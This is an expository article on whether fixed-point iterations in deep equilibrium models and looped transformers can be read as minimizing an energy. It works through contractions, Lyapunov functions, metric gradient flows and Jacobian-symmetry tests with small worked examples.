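# Does a learned fixed-point iteration minimize an objective function?

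## Networks that repeat one update until it settles

A fixed-point iteration applies a function repeatedly to its own output until the output stops changing. The Babylonian method for square roots is one example. To find √2, it starts with a positive guess z and repeatedly replaces z with the average of z and 2/z. A first guess of 1 leads to 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142. After that the guesses barely change, because √2 is the positive number that the averaging step leaves unchanged.

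Some neural networks compute their answers in the same way, with a function learned from data in place of the averaging step. The state z is then a long list of numbers. The learned function f, the update map, takes the current state to the next one, usually with an input x (a sentence, say, or a puzzle) held fixed throughout:

zₖ₊₁ = f(zₖ, x)

A fixed point is a state z* with f(z*, x) = z*. The residual r(z) = z − f(z, x) is zero exactly at the fixed points, and each update subtracts it: z ← z − r(z). Numerical optimizers take steps of a similar form. Whether a given network minimizes an objective, as people often say such networks do, depends on the mathematical properties of f.

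### Deep equilibrium models

An ordinary deep network passes its input through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. By 2019 several groups had found that a network could use the same weights in every layer and still do well. In *Deep Equilibrium Models*, Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019) studied what happens as more of these identical layers are added without limit. In the networks they tried, each further layer changed the state less than the one before, and the state approached a fixed point. They therefore defined the network's output as the fixed point itself, regardless of how it is found. This deep equilibrium model is in effect an infinitely deep network with the weights of a single layer.

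The update map in such a model receives the input x at every step, which is called input injection. This makes the fixed point depend on x. If x entered only through the starting state, any iteration whose endpoint doesn't depend on that state would reach the same point for every input. According to *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026), a network without input injection can drift away from its input over many repetitions.

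The simplest way to find the fixed point is to start from zero and apply f until two successive states differ by less than some tolerance. Another is to solve r(z) = 0 with a root-finding algorithm. Bai and colleagues used Broyden's method, which keeps a running estimate of how r responds to changes in z and uses it to step towards the root. *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (2025) describes a later shift to Anderson's method, which needs less computation. It blends the last few states, using weights that make the blended residual as small as possible. Geng and Kolter (2023), in *TorchDEQ*, a software library for these models, stress that the definition of the network is separate from the solver that computes its output. In one experiment by Bai and colleagues, a deep stack of identical layers, which applies f repeatedly, oscillated around the fixed point late in training, while Broyden's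 method still converged reliably.

Training needs to know how the fixed point moves when the weights θ change. The Jacobian of f is the matrix of its partial derivatives, which says how a small change in each coordinate of z changes each coordinate of f(z). Call it J at the fixed point. A small change in θ shifts the output of f directly, and it also shifts z*, which feeds back into f through J. Hence dz*/dθ = J · dz*/dθ + ∂f/∂θ, and solving for the unknown gives

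dz*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂f/∂θ,

where I is the identity matrix. The implicit function theorem guarantees that this is legitimate whenever I − J has an inverse. The formula involves only the fixed point and none of the states on the way to it, so the memory that training needs does not grow with the number of steps. On WikiText-103, a standard language-modelling test, Bai and colleagues matched a 16-layer transformer of similar size (a perplexity of 24.2 against 24.3, where lower is better) with 2.7 gigabytes of memory in place of 8.5. The price was speed: against an 18-layer transformer, training took 2.8 times as long.

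Training adjusts the weights θ to minimize the error of the network's outputs. The question here is whether each run of the trained network also minimizes an objective, this time over the state z with θ held fixed.

The looped transformer, which applies the same block of transformer layers repeatedly to its own output, is now the most used network of this kind for reasoning tasks. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026) trace the idea back to the Universal Transformer and other designs of the late 2010s in *Looped Transformers*. Looping is attractive because a small model can do more computation on a hard problem by looping longer. Liu (2026) solved 97.9% of the puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of hard sudokus, with a network of only 7 million parameters in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is rumoured to loop as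 well, and Raschka (2026) discusses this possibility in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*.

Most looped transformers run for a number of loops that the designer sets or samples, and their definition does not require them to reach a fixed point. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report that the states of the language model Huginn come close to fixed points, but those of another, Ouro, do not. Other designs require the loop to settle. In *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026) stop the loop when the residual falls below a threshold, so harder puzzles get more loops. In *Solve the Loop*, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) return to the deep equilibrium approach. An ordinary transformer proposes an answer, and a second network refines it with Anderson's method until it is nearly a fixed point.

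### Why repetition settles

Whether repeating f leads anywhere depends on what f does to distances. A map is a contraction if there is a number q below one such that

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ q ‖u − v‖

for every pair of states u and v. One update then brings any two states closer together by at least the factor q. Stefan Banach proved in 1922 that a contraction has exactly one fixed point and that repetition reaches it from every starting state.

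The proof is short. Each step of the iteration is at most q times as long as the step before, so the lengths of the steps add up to a finite total, as in a geometric series, and the states close in on a limit. Since f is continuous, it leaves that limit unchanged. A second fixed point cannot exist: f would leave the distance between the two as it was, and a contraction has to shrink it. The same inequality gives the speed:

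‖zₖ − z*‖ ≤ qᵏ ‖z₀ − z*‖

With q = 0.5, ten updates cut the distance to the fixed point about a thousandfold. It also follows that a state z is within ‖r(z)‖/(1 − q) of the fixed point. A small residual is therefore good evidence that z is close to the fixed point when q is 0.5, but much weaker evidence when q is 0.99, because the distance can then be up to 100 times the norm of the residual.

The theorem's only hypothesis about f concerns distances between pairs of states. Neither the statement nor the proof involves an objective or any other way of ranking states as better or worse.

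Making an update a contraction is easy, but the resulting fixed point may not solve the task. Pethick (2026), in *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model*, studies updates that mix a fraction β of the encoded input with a fraction 1 − β of the block's output. If the block alone stretches distances by a factor of at most L, the mixture stretches them by at most (1 − β)L, so a large enough β turns any block with a finite L into a contraction. *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) tests different injection strengths in a looped network trained on sudokus. At the learned strength of 0.47, the iteration reached an attracting fixed point on 91% of the puzzles. At 0.1 it did not converge. Above 0.7 it converged within a few steps to a unique fixed point, as the theory predicts, but that fixed point no longer solved the puzzle.

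For a trained network, we seldom know a q that holds for all pairs of states, so researchers usually examine the Jacobian J of the update at a fixed point z* instead. A small displacement d from z* becomes roughly Jd after one update and J²d after two, so whether it grows or shrinks depends on the eigenvalues of J, the factors by which J scales certain directions. The largest absolute value among them is the spectral radius. If it is below one, every run that starts near enough to z* converges to it, and if it is above one, some small displacements grow. This result is weaker than Banach's theorem because it covers only a neighbourhood of z* and allows other fixed points elsewhere.

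When the spectral radius of J is below one, (I − J)⁻¹ equals the infinite sum I + J + J² + …. Huang and colleagues explain that tracing errors back through only the last few loops of a looped model approximates the first few terms of this sum, which also connects the two ways of training.

Eigenvalues can be complex, in which case they come in pairs a ± bi. In the plane of such a pair, each update rotates the displacement from the fixed point and, in suitable coordinates, scales it by √(a² + b²), so the state spirals. *Reasoning on the Simplex* (Daulbaev, Glazkov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a trained network, the public sudoku model of Movahedi and colleagues. On one puzzle, the dominant pair near the state where the model stopped was about −0.13 ± 1.03i. Its size is 1.04, so the spiral was widening slightly. Movahedi and colleagues had anticipated such cases and proposed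 damping, which moves the state only part of the way at each update: z ← (1 − η)z + ηf(z). Damping keeps the same fixed points and changes each eigenvalue λ to 1 − η + ηλ. If every eigenvalue has a real part below one, a small enough η brings them all below one in size.

### Gradient descent is an update map too

Gradient descent is the standard way to minimize a smooth function E of many variables. The gradient ∇E(z), the list of E's partial derivatives at z, points in the direction in which E rises fastest. The method takes a small step the other way, again and again:

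z ← z − η∇E(z)

Here the step size η is a small positive number. This is a fixed-point iteration with update map f(z) = z − η∇E(z) and residual r(z) = η∇E(z). Its fixed points are the states where the gradient is zero. They include every minimum of E in the interior of its domain, along with any maxima and saddle points.

Suppose E is bowl-shaped, with curvature everywhere between two positive numbers m and M. Then for any step size η below 2/M, the update is a contraction, with q equal to the larger of |1 − ηm| and |1 − ηM|. Banach's theorem therefore applies, and the only fixed point is the minimum of E.

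A run of gradient descent on such a bowl looks like a run of a deep equilibrium model. In both, the steps shrink, the residual goes to zero and the program stops at a tolerance. This resemblance does not show that the network's residual r is a gradient or that its fixed point is a minimum, though a long tradition encourages that reading. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) presents much of the field as shaping and searching an energy, a scalar function that is low for good configurations, and counts the iterative refinement of a candidate answer among the procedures for minimizing it. That description is literally true when a designer writes down an energy E first and derives the update from it. But nobody has written down an E for a deep equilibrium model or a looped transformer. Training has shaped f to produce the right outputs, and someone still has to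 check whether r is the gradient of any function.

### A map that spirals

Two coordinates are enough to show the difficulty. Take f(z) = Az with

A = [[0.5, −0.4], [0.4, 0.5]],

where the inner brackets are the rows of the matrix. The map is linear, so its Jacobian is A everywhere. The eigenvalues are 0.5 ± 0.4i, and their size is √(0.25 + 0.16) = √0.41, about 0.64. Each update turns the state by about 39 degrees and shrinks its distance from the origin to 0.64 of what it was. The map is a contraction with q ≈ 0.64, the origin is its only fixed point, and every run spirals into it. An injected input would change little: f(z) = Az + x has its fixed point at (I − A)⁻¹x and spirals into that point in the same way.

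For comparison, gradient descent on the round bowl E(z) = ½‖z‖² can shrink the state by the same factor without turning it. The gradient at z is z, so a step size of η = 1 − √0.41, about 0.36, multiplies the state by 0.64 at each update. Both runs below start from (1, 0).

| Updates | State under f(z) = Az | State under gradient descent | Distance from the origin, both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
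| 1 | (0.50, 0.40) | (0.64, 0) | 0.64 |
| 2 | (0.09, 0.40) | (0.41, 0) | 0.41 |
| 3 | (−0.12, 0.24) | (0.26, 0) | 0.26 |
| 4 | (−0.15, 0.07) | (0.17, 0) | 0.17 |
| 5 | (−0.10, −0.02) | (0.11, 0) | 0.11 |

The last column is the same for both maps, so their plots of distance against the number of updates would be identical. Their residuals differ in length but also shrink by the same factor at every update. Gradient descent on the bowl minimizes E by construction, which leaves the question of whether the spiralling map minimizes any function.

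This map reduces the distance to the origin at every update, but its steps do not follow the slope of that distance. Each step points about 39 degrees away from the direction of the origin, always to the same side. Whether the map minimizes an objective therefore depends on whether lowering a quantity is enough or the update must also point straight down that quantity's slope. If it must, the map might still follow the slope of some less obvious function.

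## What it can mean for an iteration to minimize something

Someone who says that a network minimizes something as it iterates could mean any of four claims. All of them concern the update map f and the residual r of one network, with its input x held fixed. From strongest to weakest, they are:

1. The gradient claim: there is an energy E with r(z) = ∇E(z) at every state. Each update is then a step of gradient descent on E.
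2. The metric claim: there is an energy E with r(z) = M(z)∇E(z), where each M(z) is a symmetric and positive definite matrix. Positive definite means that dᵀM(z)d > 0 for every nonzero vector d. The update then points straight down the slope of E under some other way of measuring lengths and angles.
3. The descent claim: there is a function V with V(f(z)) < V(z) at every state that is not a fixed point. Such a V is a Lyapunov function.
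4. The minimizer claim: there is a function Φ whose minimizers are exactly the fixed points of f.

The spiralling map f(z) = Az satisfies the descent and minimizer claims but not the gradient claim. Whether it satisfies the metric claim depends on what we require of M at the fixed point.

### Following the slope of an energy

With a single variable, the gradient claim is always true, because every continuous function of one variable has an antiderivative. The Babylonian method for √2 has the residual r(z) = z/2 − 1/z, which is the derivative of

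E(z) = z²/4 − ln z.

This E has its only minimum at √2, and the method is gradient descent on E with a step size of one. However, the method does not lower E from every starting point. A first guess of 0.1 leads to 10.05, which raises E from 2.3 to 22.9. A gradient step of size one always lowers E if the curvature of E stays below 2 along the step, but at 0.1 the curvature is about 100. Gradient descent on E is therefore guaranteed to lower E only if the curvature is also suitably bounded.

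With two or more variables, the gradient claim can fail. Suppose r were the gradient of some E. Someone walking through the space of states could then add up the slope of E along the path, and the total would be the difference in E between the end and the start. On a closed loop the total would be zero. For the spiralling map, the residual is

r(z) = (0.5z₁ + 0.4z₂, −0.4z₁ + 0.5z₂).

Along an anticlockwise path around the unit circle, the component of r in the direction of travel is −0.4 at every point. Its integral around the circle is −0.4 × 2π, or about −2.5. If r were the gradient of E, E would therefore have to be about 2.5 lower on returning to the starting state. This is impossible because a function has only one value at each state, so r is not a gradient. For networks with many variables, an equivalent test is whether the Jacobian is symmetric.

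### Two claims that are nearly free

The minimizer claim is true of every map f that has a fixed point. The function Φ(z) = ‖z − f(z)‖² is never negative and is zero exactly at the fixed points, so the fixed points are its minimizers. This does not imply that the iteration approaches them. For example, the quarter turn f(z₁, z₂) = (−z₂, z₁) has the origin as its only fixed point, and Φ(z) = 2‖z‖² has its minimum there. But a run from (1, 0) returns to (1, 0) after four updates and stays at distance 1 from the origin throughout.

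The descent claim does exclude cycles, because V would have to decrease around the cycle and yet return to its starting value. *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems* (Mireles James, 2026) applies this argument to a simplified model of self-attention, the operation transformers use to mix information between words. For some weights the model has periodic orbits and therefore no strict Lyapunov function.

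For maps that converge, however, the descent claim excludes very little. Suppose f is a contraction with factor q. Applying the contraction inequality to the pair z and f(z) gives

‖f(z) − f(f(z))‖ ≤ q ‖z − f(z)‖,

so each update multiplies Φ by at most q². Banach's theorem gives the same bound for the squared distance to the fixed point. Every contraction thus has at least two Lyapunov functions, and neither required any knowledge of what the network computes. In the running example, each update multiplies ‖z‖² by exactly 0.41. It does the same to Φ, which here equals 0.41‖z‖².

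Any program that stops at a tolerance has an even more trivial function of this kind. Let V(z) be the number of updates the program makes before it stops when it starts from z. V falls by exactly one at every update. It is a valid function of the state, but it is useless as an explanation of the network because the only way to evaluate it is to run the network and count the updates.

A map need not even be a contraction. The linear map f(z) = (0.5z₁ + 2z₂, 0.5z₂) sends (0, 1) to (2, 0.5), which more than doubles its distance from the origin, although every run converges to the origin in the end. Any five updates in a row do reduce the distance. Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, use averaging to deal with temporary setbacks of this sort. Let W(z) be the average of ‖·‖² over z and the next four states. One update drops the first of these five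 terms and adds a new one at the end, so

W(f(z)) − W(z) = (‖f⁵(z)‖² − ‖z‖²)/5,

where f⁵ means five updates. The right-hand side is negative away from the origin, so W falls at every step although the distance itself does not.

Daskalakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis (2017) went further in *A Converse to Banach's Fixed Point Theorem and its CLS Completeness*. Suppose that a continuous map has a single fixed point, that every run converges to it, and that repeatedly applying the map shrinks some neighbourhood of the fixed point, as a whole, to that point. Then for any number c between 0 and 1, there is a distance under which the map is a contraction with factor c. Their proof is non-constructive, and a suitable distance can be hard to guess. For example, power iteration finds the dominant eigenvector of a matrix by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and rescaling the result. It is not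 generally a contraction under any of the usual ℓₚ norms, but they found another distance under which it is. For any such distance d, d(z, f(z)) is a Lyapunov function. Convergence of this kind therefore guarantees that a Lyapunov function exists, so finding one adds nothing to the evidence that the network converges.

The same is true in continuous time, where the state moves with velocity −r(z), written ż = −r(z). The iteration takes steps of size one along this flow. Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2018) point out in *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* that a smooth Lyapunov function exists whenever the fixed point is asymptotically stable, meaning that runs starting near it stay near it and converge to it. Giesl, Hafstein and Suhr (2022) show in *Existence of complete Lyapunov functions with prescribed orbital derivative* that one can choose in advance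 how fast the function falls on any compact set of states that avoids the fixed points, the cycles and a few related states.

### Downhill in another geometry

The metric claim looks much more demanding, because it concerns the direction of the update. A small step of fixed length lowers E the most in the direction of steepest descent, so this direction depends on how one measures length. Surace and colleagues illustrate this with a mountaineer who draws a route perpendicular to the contour lines of a map. On a sheared map of the same mountain, the same rule produces a different route. If a small step d has length √(dᵀGd) for some positive definite matrix G, then the steepest descent direction is −G⁻¹∇E, and G⁻¹ is the matrix M in the metric claim. A Riemannian metric is a choice of such a G at every state.

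A small example shows how the metric claim can hold when the gradient claim fails. Take the update

f(z) = (0.8z₁ − 0.2z₂, 0.6z₂),

whose residual is r(z) = (0.2z₁ + 0.2z₂, 0.4z₂). The walk around the unit circle gives a total of about −0.63, so r is not a gradient. Now describe the state by u = z₁ − z₂ and v = z₂, which amounts to shearing the map. In these coordinates the update multiplies u by 0.8 and v by 0.6, and this is plain gradient descent on E = 0.1u² + 0.2v². Back in the original coordinates, r(z) = M∇E(z) with the constant matrix M = [[2, 1], [1, 1]]. The network designer's choice of coordinates had hidden an ordinary energy.

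Along the flow ż = −M(z)∇E(z), the energy changes at the rate −∇EᵀM∇E, which is negative wherever the gradient is nonzero. Discrete updates also decrease the energy there if the steps are small enough. So the metric claim implies descent under the same step-size condition as the gradient claim.

The claim is informative when someone can write down both E and M beforehand. *Continuous-Time Dynamics of the Difference-of-Convex Algorithm* (2026) gives one example. The algorithm minimizes g − h, where g and h are convex (bowl-shaped) functions. In the continuous-time version, the metric is G, the matrix of second derivatives of g, and the objective falls at a rate equal to the squared speed of the state in that metric. Mireles James restates another case, in which the simplified self-attention model, under certain symmetry conditions on its weights, climbs an explicit function in an explicit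 metric that varies with the state. Querol, Hayashi and Nagahara (2026) train a model of this type in *Give Me a Brake!*, where M is a learned positive number times the identity matrix.

If M is free, on the other hand, almost any descending flow qualifies. Bárta, Chill and Fašangová (2012) proved this in a paper whose title states the result, *Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system*. For a flow, a function V is a strict Lyapunov function if

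∇V(z)·r(z) > 0 wherever r(z) ≠ 0.

Their theorem assumes only that r is continuous and that V has continuous first derivatives. It gives a Riemannian metric, on the set of states where r(z) ≠ 0, in which r is the gradient of V.

At a state where r(z) is nonzero, the inequality means that r(z) is not tangent to the level set of V. Every vector is therefore the sum of a part along the level set and a multiple of r(z). We can define a metric in which r(z) is perpendicular to the level set and has squared length ∇V(z)·r(z). In this metric, r(z) is the gradient of V. Lengths along the level set remain free, so many metrics work.

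For the spiralling map one can write the matrix out. Let V(z) = ½‖z‖², whose ordinary gradient at z is z itself. Along the flow, V falls at the rate z·r(z) = 0.5‖z‖², so it is a strict Lyapunov function. At the state (1, 0) the residual is (0.5, −0.4), and

M = [[0.5, −0.4], [−0.4, 0.5]]

turns the gradient (1, 0) into that residual. This matrix is symmetric, and its eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, so it is positive definite. Its lower right entry could be any number above 0.32. At other states M has the same form but turns along with the direction of z. So away from the origin the spiralling map follows a gradient, in a geometry made to fit it.

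Shoji and colleagues work out how distorted the fitted geometry has to be. They write about learning rules that change a network's weights, but the algebra applies equally to a changing state. Let ψ be the angle between an update and the ordinary downhill direction. The condition number of a positive definite matrix is the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. Among all matrices that turn the gradient into the update, the smallest possible condition number is

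κ = (1 + |sin ψ|)/(1 − |sin ψ|).

An ordinary gradient step has ψ = 0 and κ = 1. The spiralling map has ψ ≈ 39°, which gives κ ≈ 4.3, while the simple matrix above has a condition number of 9. A suitable matrix exists for every angle below 90°, but its minimum condition number rises to about 14 at 60° and about 13,000 at 89°. A researcher who reports κ along with the energy at least shows how much the claim of minimization depends on the matrix.

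### What goes wrong at the fixed point

The theorem of Bárta, Chill and Fašangová excludes the states where r(z) = 0, which matter most for a network whose output is a fixed point. In the running example, the fixed point is the origin. As z approaches it, the fitted matrix M stays at [[0.5, −0.4], [−0.4, 0.5]] along the horizontal axis and at [[0.5, 0.4], [0.4, 0.5]] along the vertical axis, so no value at the origin makes M continuous.

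Choosing a different M or E cannot fix this. Suppose that r(z) = M(z)∇E(z) holds around a fixed point z*, that M is continuous and positive definite there, and that E has continuous second derivatives. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of E at z*. Since ∇E(z*) = 0, the residual near z* is approximately M(z*)H(z − z*), so the Jacobian of r at z* is M(z*)H. This matrix has the same eigenvalues as M^½HM^½, where M^½ is the positive definite square root of M(z*). Those eigenvalues are real because M^½HM^½ is symmetric. If the Jacobian of r at z* has any non-real eigenvalue, the metric claim therefore fails for every such E and M. In the running example, the Jacobian of r at the origin has eigenvalues 0.5 ± 0.4i, so no smooth energy and continuous metric can describe the map around the origin.

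Bárta proves this result in *Every evolution equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system*, a sequel to the 2012 paper, and remarks that it typically applies where orbits spiral around the fixed point. For example, a weight on a spring with light friction loses mechanical energy while its position and velocity together spiral into the resting state.

Each eigenvalue of the residual's Jacobian is one minus an eigenvalue of the update map's Jacobian, so researchers can apply the test to any eigenvalues they have computed for a trained network. In the public sudoku model described earlier, the dominant pair of eigenvalues was complex near the state where the model stopped on one puzzle. If there is a fixed point nearby with a similar pair, the metric claim fails there.

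Even when the eigenvalues are real, a particular energy may not have a metric that is smooth at the minimum. Surace and colleagues give the example of the flow ż = −z with V(z) = z⁴. V falls along every run, but writing z = M(z) · 4z³ gives M(z) = 1/(4z²), which grows without limit as z approaches zero. With V(z) = ½z², M is simply 1. Brooks and Maas (2022) give the exact condition in *Characterisation of gradient flows for a given functional*. Suppose that E has a single critical point, a minimum z* with an invertible H, and that E falls strictly along the flow everywhere else. Let Λ be the Jacobian of r at z*. Under mild smoothness assumptions, a metric that is smooth everywhere, including at z*, exists exactly when HΛ is symmetric and positive definite.

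Brooks and Maas also describe a classical setting in which a quantity can always decrease without the dynamics being its gradient flow in any Riemannian metric. A Markov chain jumps at random between a finite number of states, and under mild conditions its probabilities settle to a stationary distribution. The relative entropy, a measure of how far the current probabilities are from the stationary ones, falls along every such chain. But the chain is a gradient flow of relative entropy in some Riemannian metric only if it is reversible, meaning that in the stationary distribution equal amounts of probability pass in each direction between any two states. A chain that jumps only from a to b, from b to c and from c back to a is not reversible. If each jump occurs at rate one, the chain's nonzero eigenvalues are −1.5 ± 0.87i, so by the eigenvalue test it is not a gradient flow of any other smooth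 energy either.

In *Reciprocity Separates Gradient Flow from Rotation in Conservative Physical Learning*, Niu, Bi and van Wyk (2026) deliberately build the same kind of spiral into a mathematical model of a material that learns through its own physical response. A controller pulls the output error towards zero at a rate α while rotating it at a rate Ω. The squared error falls continuously at a speed that depends only on α and the size of the error, so the rotation would not be visible in a plot of the loss over time in this continuous model. The rotation does appear in the eigenvalues −α ± iΩ, which rule out a smooth gradient flow near the solution. The running example has α = 0.5 and Ω = 0.4.

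With separate updates, turning does affect the speed. Without it, the spiralling map would multiply ‖z‖² by 0.25 at each update instead of 0.41.

Four maps from this section distinguish each claim from all the others. In the column for the metric claim, M must be continuous at the fixed point and E must have continuous second derivatives.

| Update map | Gradient | Metric | Descent | Minimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
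| Gradient descent on a round bowl, f(z) = 0.64z | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Sheared bowl, f(z) = (0.8z₁ − 0.2z₂, 0.6z₂) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Spiral, f(z) = Az | no | no | yes | yes |
| Quarter turn, f(z) = (−z₂, z₁) | no | no | no | yes |

The metric claim for the spiral fails at a single point, but the problem there affects the whole construction. An injected input moves the fixed point, and the fitted matrix at z then depends on the direction from the fixed point to z. Writing down the energy ½‖z − z*‖² and its metric therefore requires knowing the network's answer first.

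### Objectives that could turn out to be wrong

Surace and colleagues make a related complaint about the common proposal in neuroscience that synapses change by gradient descent on some objective function. A metric on a space of n variables involves n(n + 1)/2 separate functions, or 500,500 for a thousand variables. Without constraints on these functions, the proposal is compatible with so many paths that it predicts little. Surace and colleagues prefer to choose the metric first, for instance from the metabolic energy needed to change each synapse, and then check whether the observed changes follow the gradient.

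The claim that a network minimizes an objective is useful only if one function E(z, x) covers all inputs x and can be defined without using the answers. The squared distance to the fixed point, ‖z − z*(x)‖², fails the second condition because it contains the answer, z*(x). The number of updates remaining also fails it, because computing that number requires a complete run.

The squared residual ‖z − f(z, x)‖² is a harder case. It is defined for all inputs, and anyone can evaluate it without knowing the answer. But it is built from the update map f, so any fixed point of f minimizes it, whatever training has produced. If two networks give different answers to the same question, each answer minimizes its own network's squared residual.

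The squared residual can still be a meaningful objective when someone wants to solve the equation z = f(z, x) for its own sake. For f(z, x) = Az + x, it is ‖(I − A)z − x‖², the least-squares error in a system of linear equations. An engineer who needs to solve that system would write down this error before choosing a method, and could use it to compare the spiralling iteration with very different solvers. But a trained network's equation is rarely one that anyone already wanted to solve.

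Sudoku has a more promising objective. Let E(z, x) count the repeated digits in the rows, columns and boxes of the grid that the state z encodes, plus the clues in x that the grid contradicts. The same definition applies to every puzzle, and computing E does not require solving the puzzle. A correct solution has E = 0. Because E is defined independently of the network, the claim that each update lowers E can be false. A researcher could record the grid after every update and find that E rises for several updates before it falls to zero. The network would then have converged to a minimizer of E without lowering E at every update. Some other simple function might still decrease at every update in those runs, but someone would have to specify it and test it on new puzzles.

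## How to tell whether an update is a gradient step

The partial derivatives of a residual r determine whether r is the gradient of an energy, so a researcher doesn't have to guess the energy first. Where derivatives are hard to get, a researcher can integrate r around closed loops or push the network slightly and see how its fixed point moves.

### The Jacobian test

If the residual r(z) = z − f(z) has continuous derivatives on a domain without holes, it is the gradient of some energy exactly when its Jacobian J_r is symmetric at every state. Symmetry means that, for every pair of coordinates (units) i and j, a small change in unit i alters the residual of unit j at the same rate as a small change in unit j alters the residual of unit i. Because J_r = I − J_f, where J_f is the Jacobian of the update map f, J_r is symmetric exactly when J_f is.

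If r = ∇E, the entries of J_r are the second derivatives of E, so J_r is symmetric because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. An asymmetric Jacobian at even a single state therefore shows that r is not a gradient. Reehorst and Schniter (2018) use this in *Regularization by Denoising* to prove that no penalty function has the gradient z − f(z) when f is an image denoiser with an asymmetric Jacobian. Complex eigenvalues of the Jacobian, like those of the public sudoku model, also rule out a gradient, because a symmetric matrix has only real ones.

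The other half constructs the energy. Define

E(z) = ∫₀¹ r(tz)·z dt,

which adds up the slope along the straight line from the origin to z. Its derivative with respect to zᵢ is

∫₀¹ [rᵢ(tz) + t Σⱼ zⱼ ∂rⱼ/∂zᵢ(tz)] dt.

If J_r is symmetric, we can replace ∂rⱼ/∂zᵢ with ∂rᵢ/∂zⱼ. The bracket is then the derivative of t·rᵢ(tz) with respect to t, so the integral equals rᵢ(z), as required.

The formula returns a function even when r has no energy. In the running example,

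J_r = [[0.5, 0.4], [−0.4, 0.5]],

which is not symmetric. The integral gives E(z) = 0.25‖z‖², whose gradient is 0.5z. The actual residual has a further part, (0.4z₂, −0.4z₁), which is perpendicular to z and so contributes nothing along lines through the origin.

### Loops and holes

A walk around the unit circle has already shown that this residual is not a gradient. The Jacobian test is the same test on very small loops. Around a square of side h in the plane of units 1 and 2, walked anticlockwise, the slopes add up to approximately

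h² (∂r₂/∂z₁ − ∂r₁/∂z₂).

We can tile the interior of a larger loop with such squares. The paths around neighbouring squares run along their shared edge in opposite directions, so the contributions from the inner edges cancel and only those from the outer loop remain. In the running example, the expression in brackets is −0.4 − 0.4 = −0.8 at every state. The unit circle encloses an area of π, so the total around it is −0.8π ≈ −2.5, which agrees with the value found earlier.

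The tiling breaks down if the loop surrounds a hole. Suppose we divide the running example's residual by ‖z‖². The new field has no value at the origin, but its Jacobian is symmetric at every other state. In any small region away from the origin, the field is the gradient of

0.5 ln‖z‖ − 0.4θ,

where θ is the angle of z in polar coordinates. On the unit circle, however, it equals r, so the total around the circle is still −0.8π. The would-be energy resembles the ramp of a multi-storey car park, where a full turn ends on a different level.

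A missing point creates this problem only in the plane. In three or more dimensions, you can move any loop past the point and shrink it, so the Jacobian test still works. This matters for networks that divide the state by its length, which is undefined only at the origin.

### Pushes and responses

The response version of the test requires only fixed points. It adds a constant input vector x to every update, so the iteration becomes z ← f(z) + x and the residual becomes r(z) − x. If r = ∇E, the new residual is the gradient of E(z) − xᵀz, with the same E for every x. Once the iteration settles, its fixed point z* satisfies r(z*) = x, so a small change in x moves z* by J_r⁻¹ times that change, if J_r is invertible. The inverse is symmetric exactly when J_r is, and J_r is symmetric if r is a gradient. In that case, a small change in the input to unit 1 moves unit 2 as much as an equal change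 in the input to unit 2 moves unit 1.

In the running example, the push x = (1, 0) moves the fixed point from the origin to (1.22, 0.98), and the push x = (0, 1) moves it to (−0.98, 1.22). The first push changes the second coordinate by +0.98, while the second push changes the first coordinate by −0.98. These two responses are not equal, so the map fails the test.

If the fixed point z*(x) moves smoothly with x, unequal responses also show that it does not minimize a function of the form E(z) − xᵀz for every x, however the iteration reaches it. If it did, and G(x) were the value at the minimum, the gradient of G would be −z*(x), because a small shift of z away from a minimum has no first-order effect on the value. The responses would then be second derivatives of G with the sign reversed, so they would have to be symmetric. The spiralling map's responses are unequal, so its fixed points do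 not minimize any function of this form.

The restriction to this form is essential, because the squared distance to z*(x) always has its minimum there.

Economists use the same symmetry to decide whether a shopper's purchases maximize a utility function, which ranks baskets of goods. The Slutsky matrix records how purchases change when one price rises slightly and income rises just enough to keep the old basket affordable. If the shopper maximizes a utility function, then with income adjusted this way, adding a penny to the price of tea changes coffee purchases by as much as adding a penny to the price of coffee changes tea purchases. This holds for the same reason as for G, because the purchases are the derivatives, with respect to prices, of the lowest cost of reaching a given utility. Leonid Hurwicz and Hirofumi Uzawa proved a converse in 1971. Under regularity conditions, demand that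 uses up the budget comes from a utility function if the Slutsky matrix is symmetric and negative semidefinite, a condition on curvature. With only two goods the matrix is always symmetric, so symmetry can fail only with three or more.

### Symmetry without descent

The update f(z) = −2z passes the Jacobian test. Its residual z − f(z) = 3z is the gradient of E(z) = 1.5‖z‖². But each update doubles the distance from the origin and quadruples E.

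The trouble is that the step overshoots. Move from z to f(z) along a straight line, and let s run from 0 to 1 on the way. At the start, E changes at the rate −‖r(z)‖² per unit of s. If the curvature of E along the line is at most L, this rate rises by at most L‖r(z)‖² by the end. Adding up the changes gives

E(f(z)) ≤ E(z) − (1 − L/2)‖r(z)‖².

Every update that moves the state therefore lowers E if L is below 2, the same limit as for the Babylonian method. The curvatures of E are the eigenvalues of J_r, and each is one minus an eigenvalue of J_f. The limit on L thus means that the eigenvalues of the symmetric Jacobian J_f must stay above −1 by some fixed margin. The map f(z) = −2z violates this condition because its eigenvalues are −2, which gives E a curvature of 3.

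Damping can fix such an update. With z ← z − ηr(z), the condition becomes η < 2/L. In the example, the limit is 2/3, and η = 1/3 reaches the minimum in one update. Querol and colleagues prove a similar result for residuals of the form m(z)∇E(z), where m(z) is a positive number. If m never exceeds m_max and η is at most 1/(L·m_max), each update lowers E by at least ½ηm(z)‖∇E(z)‖².

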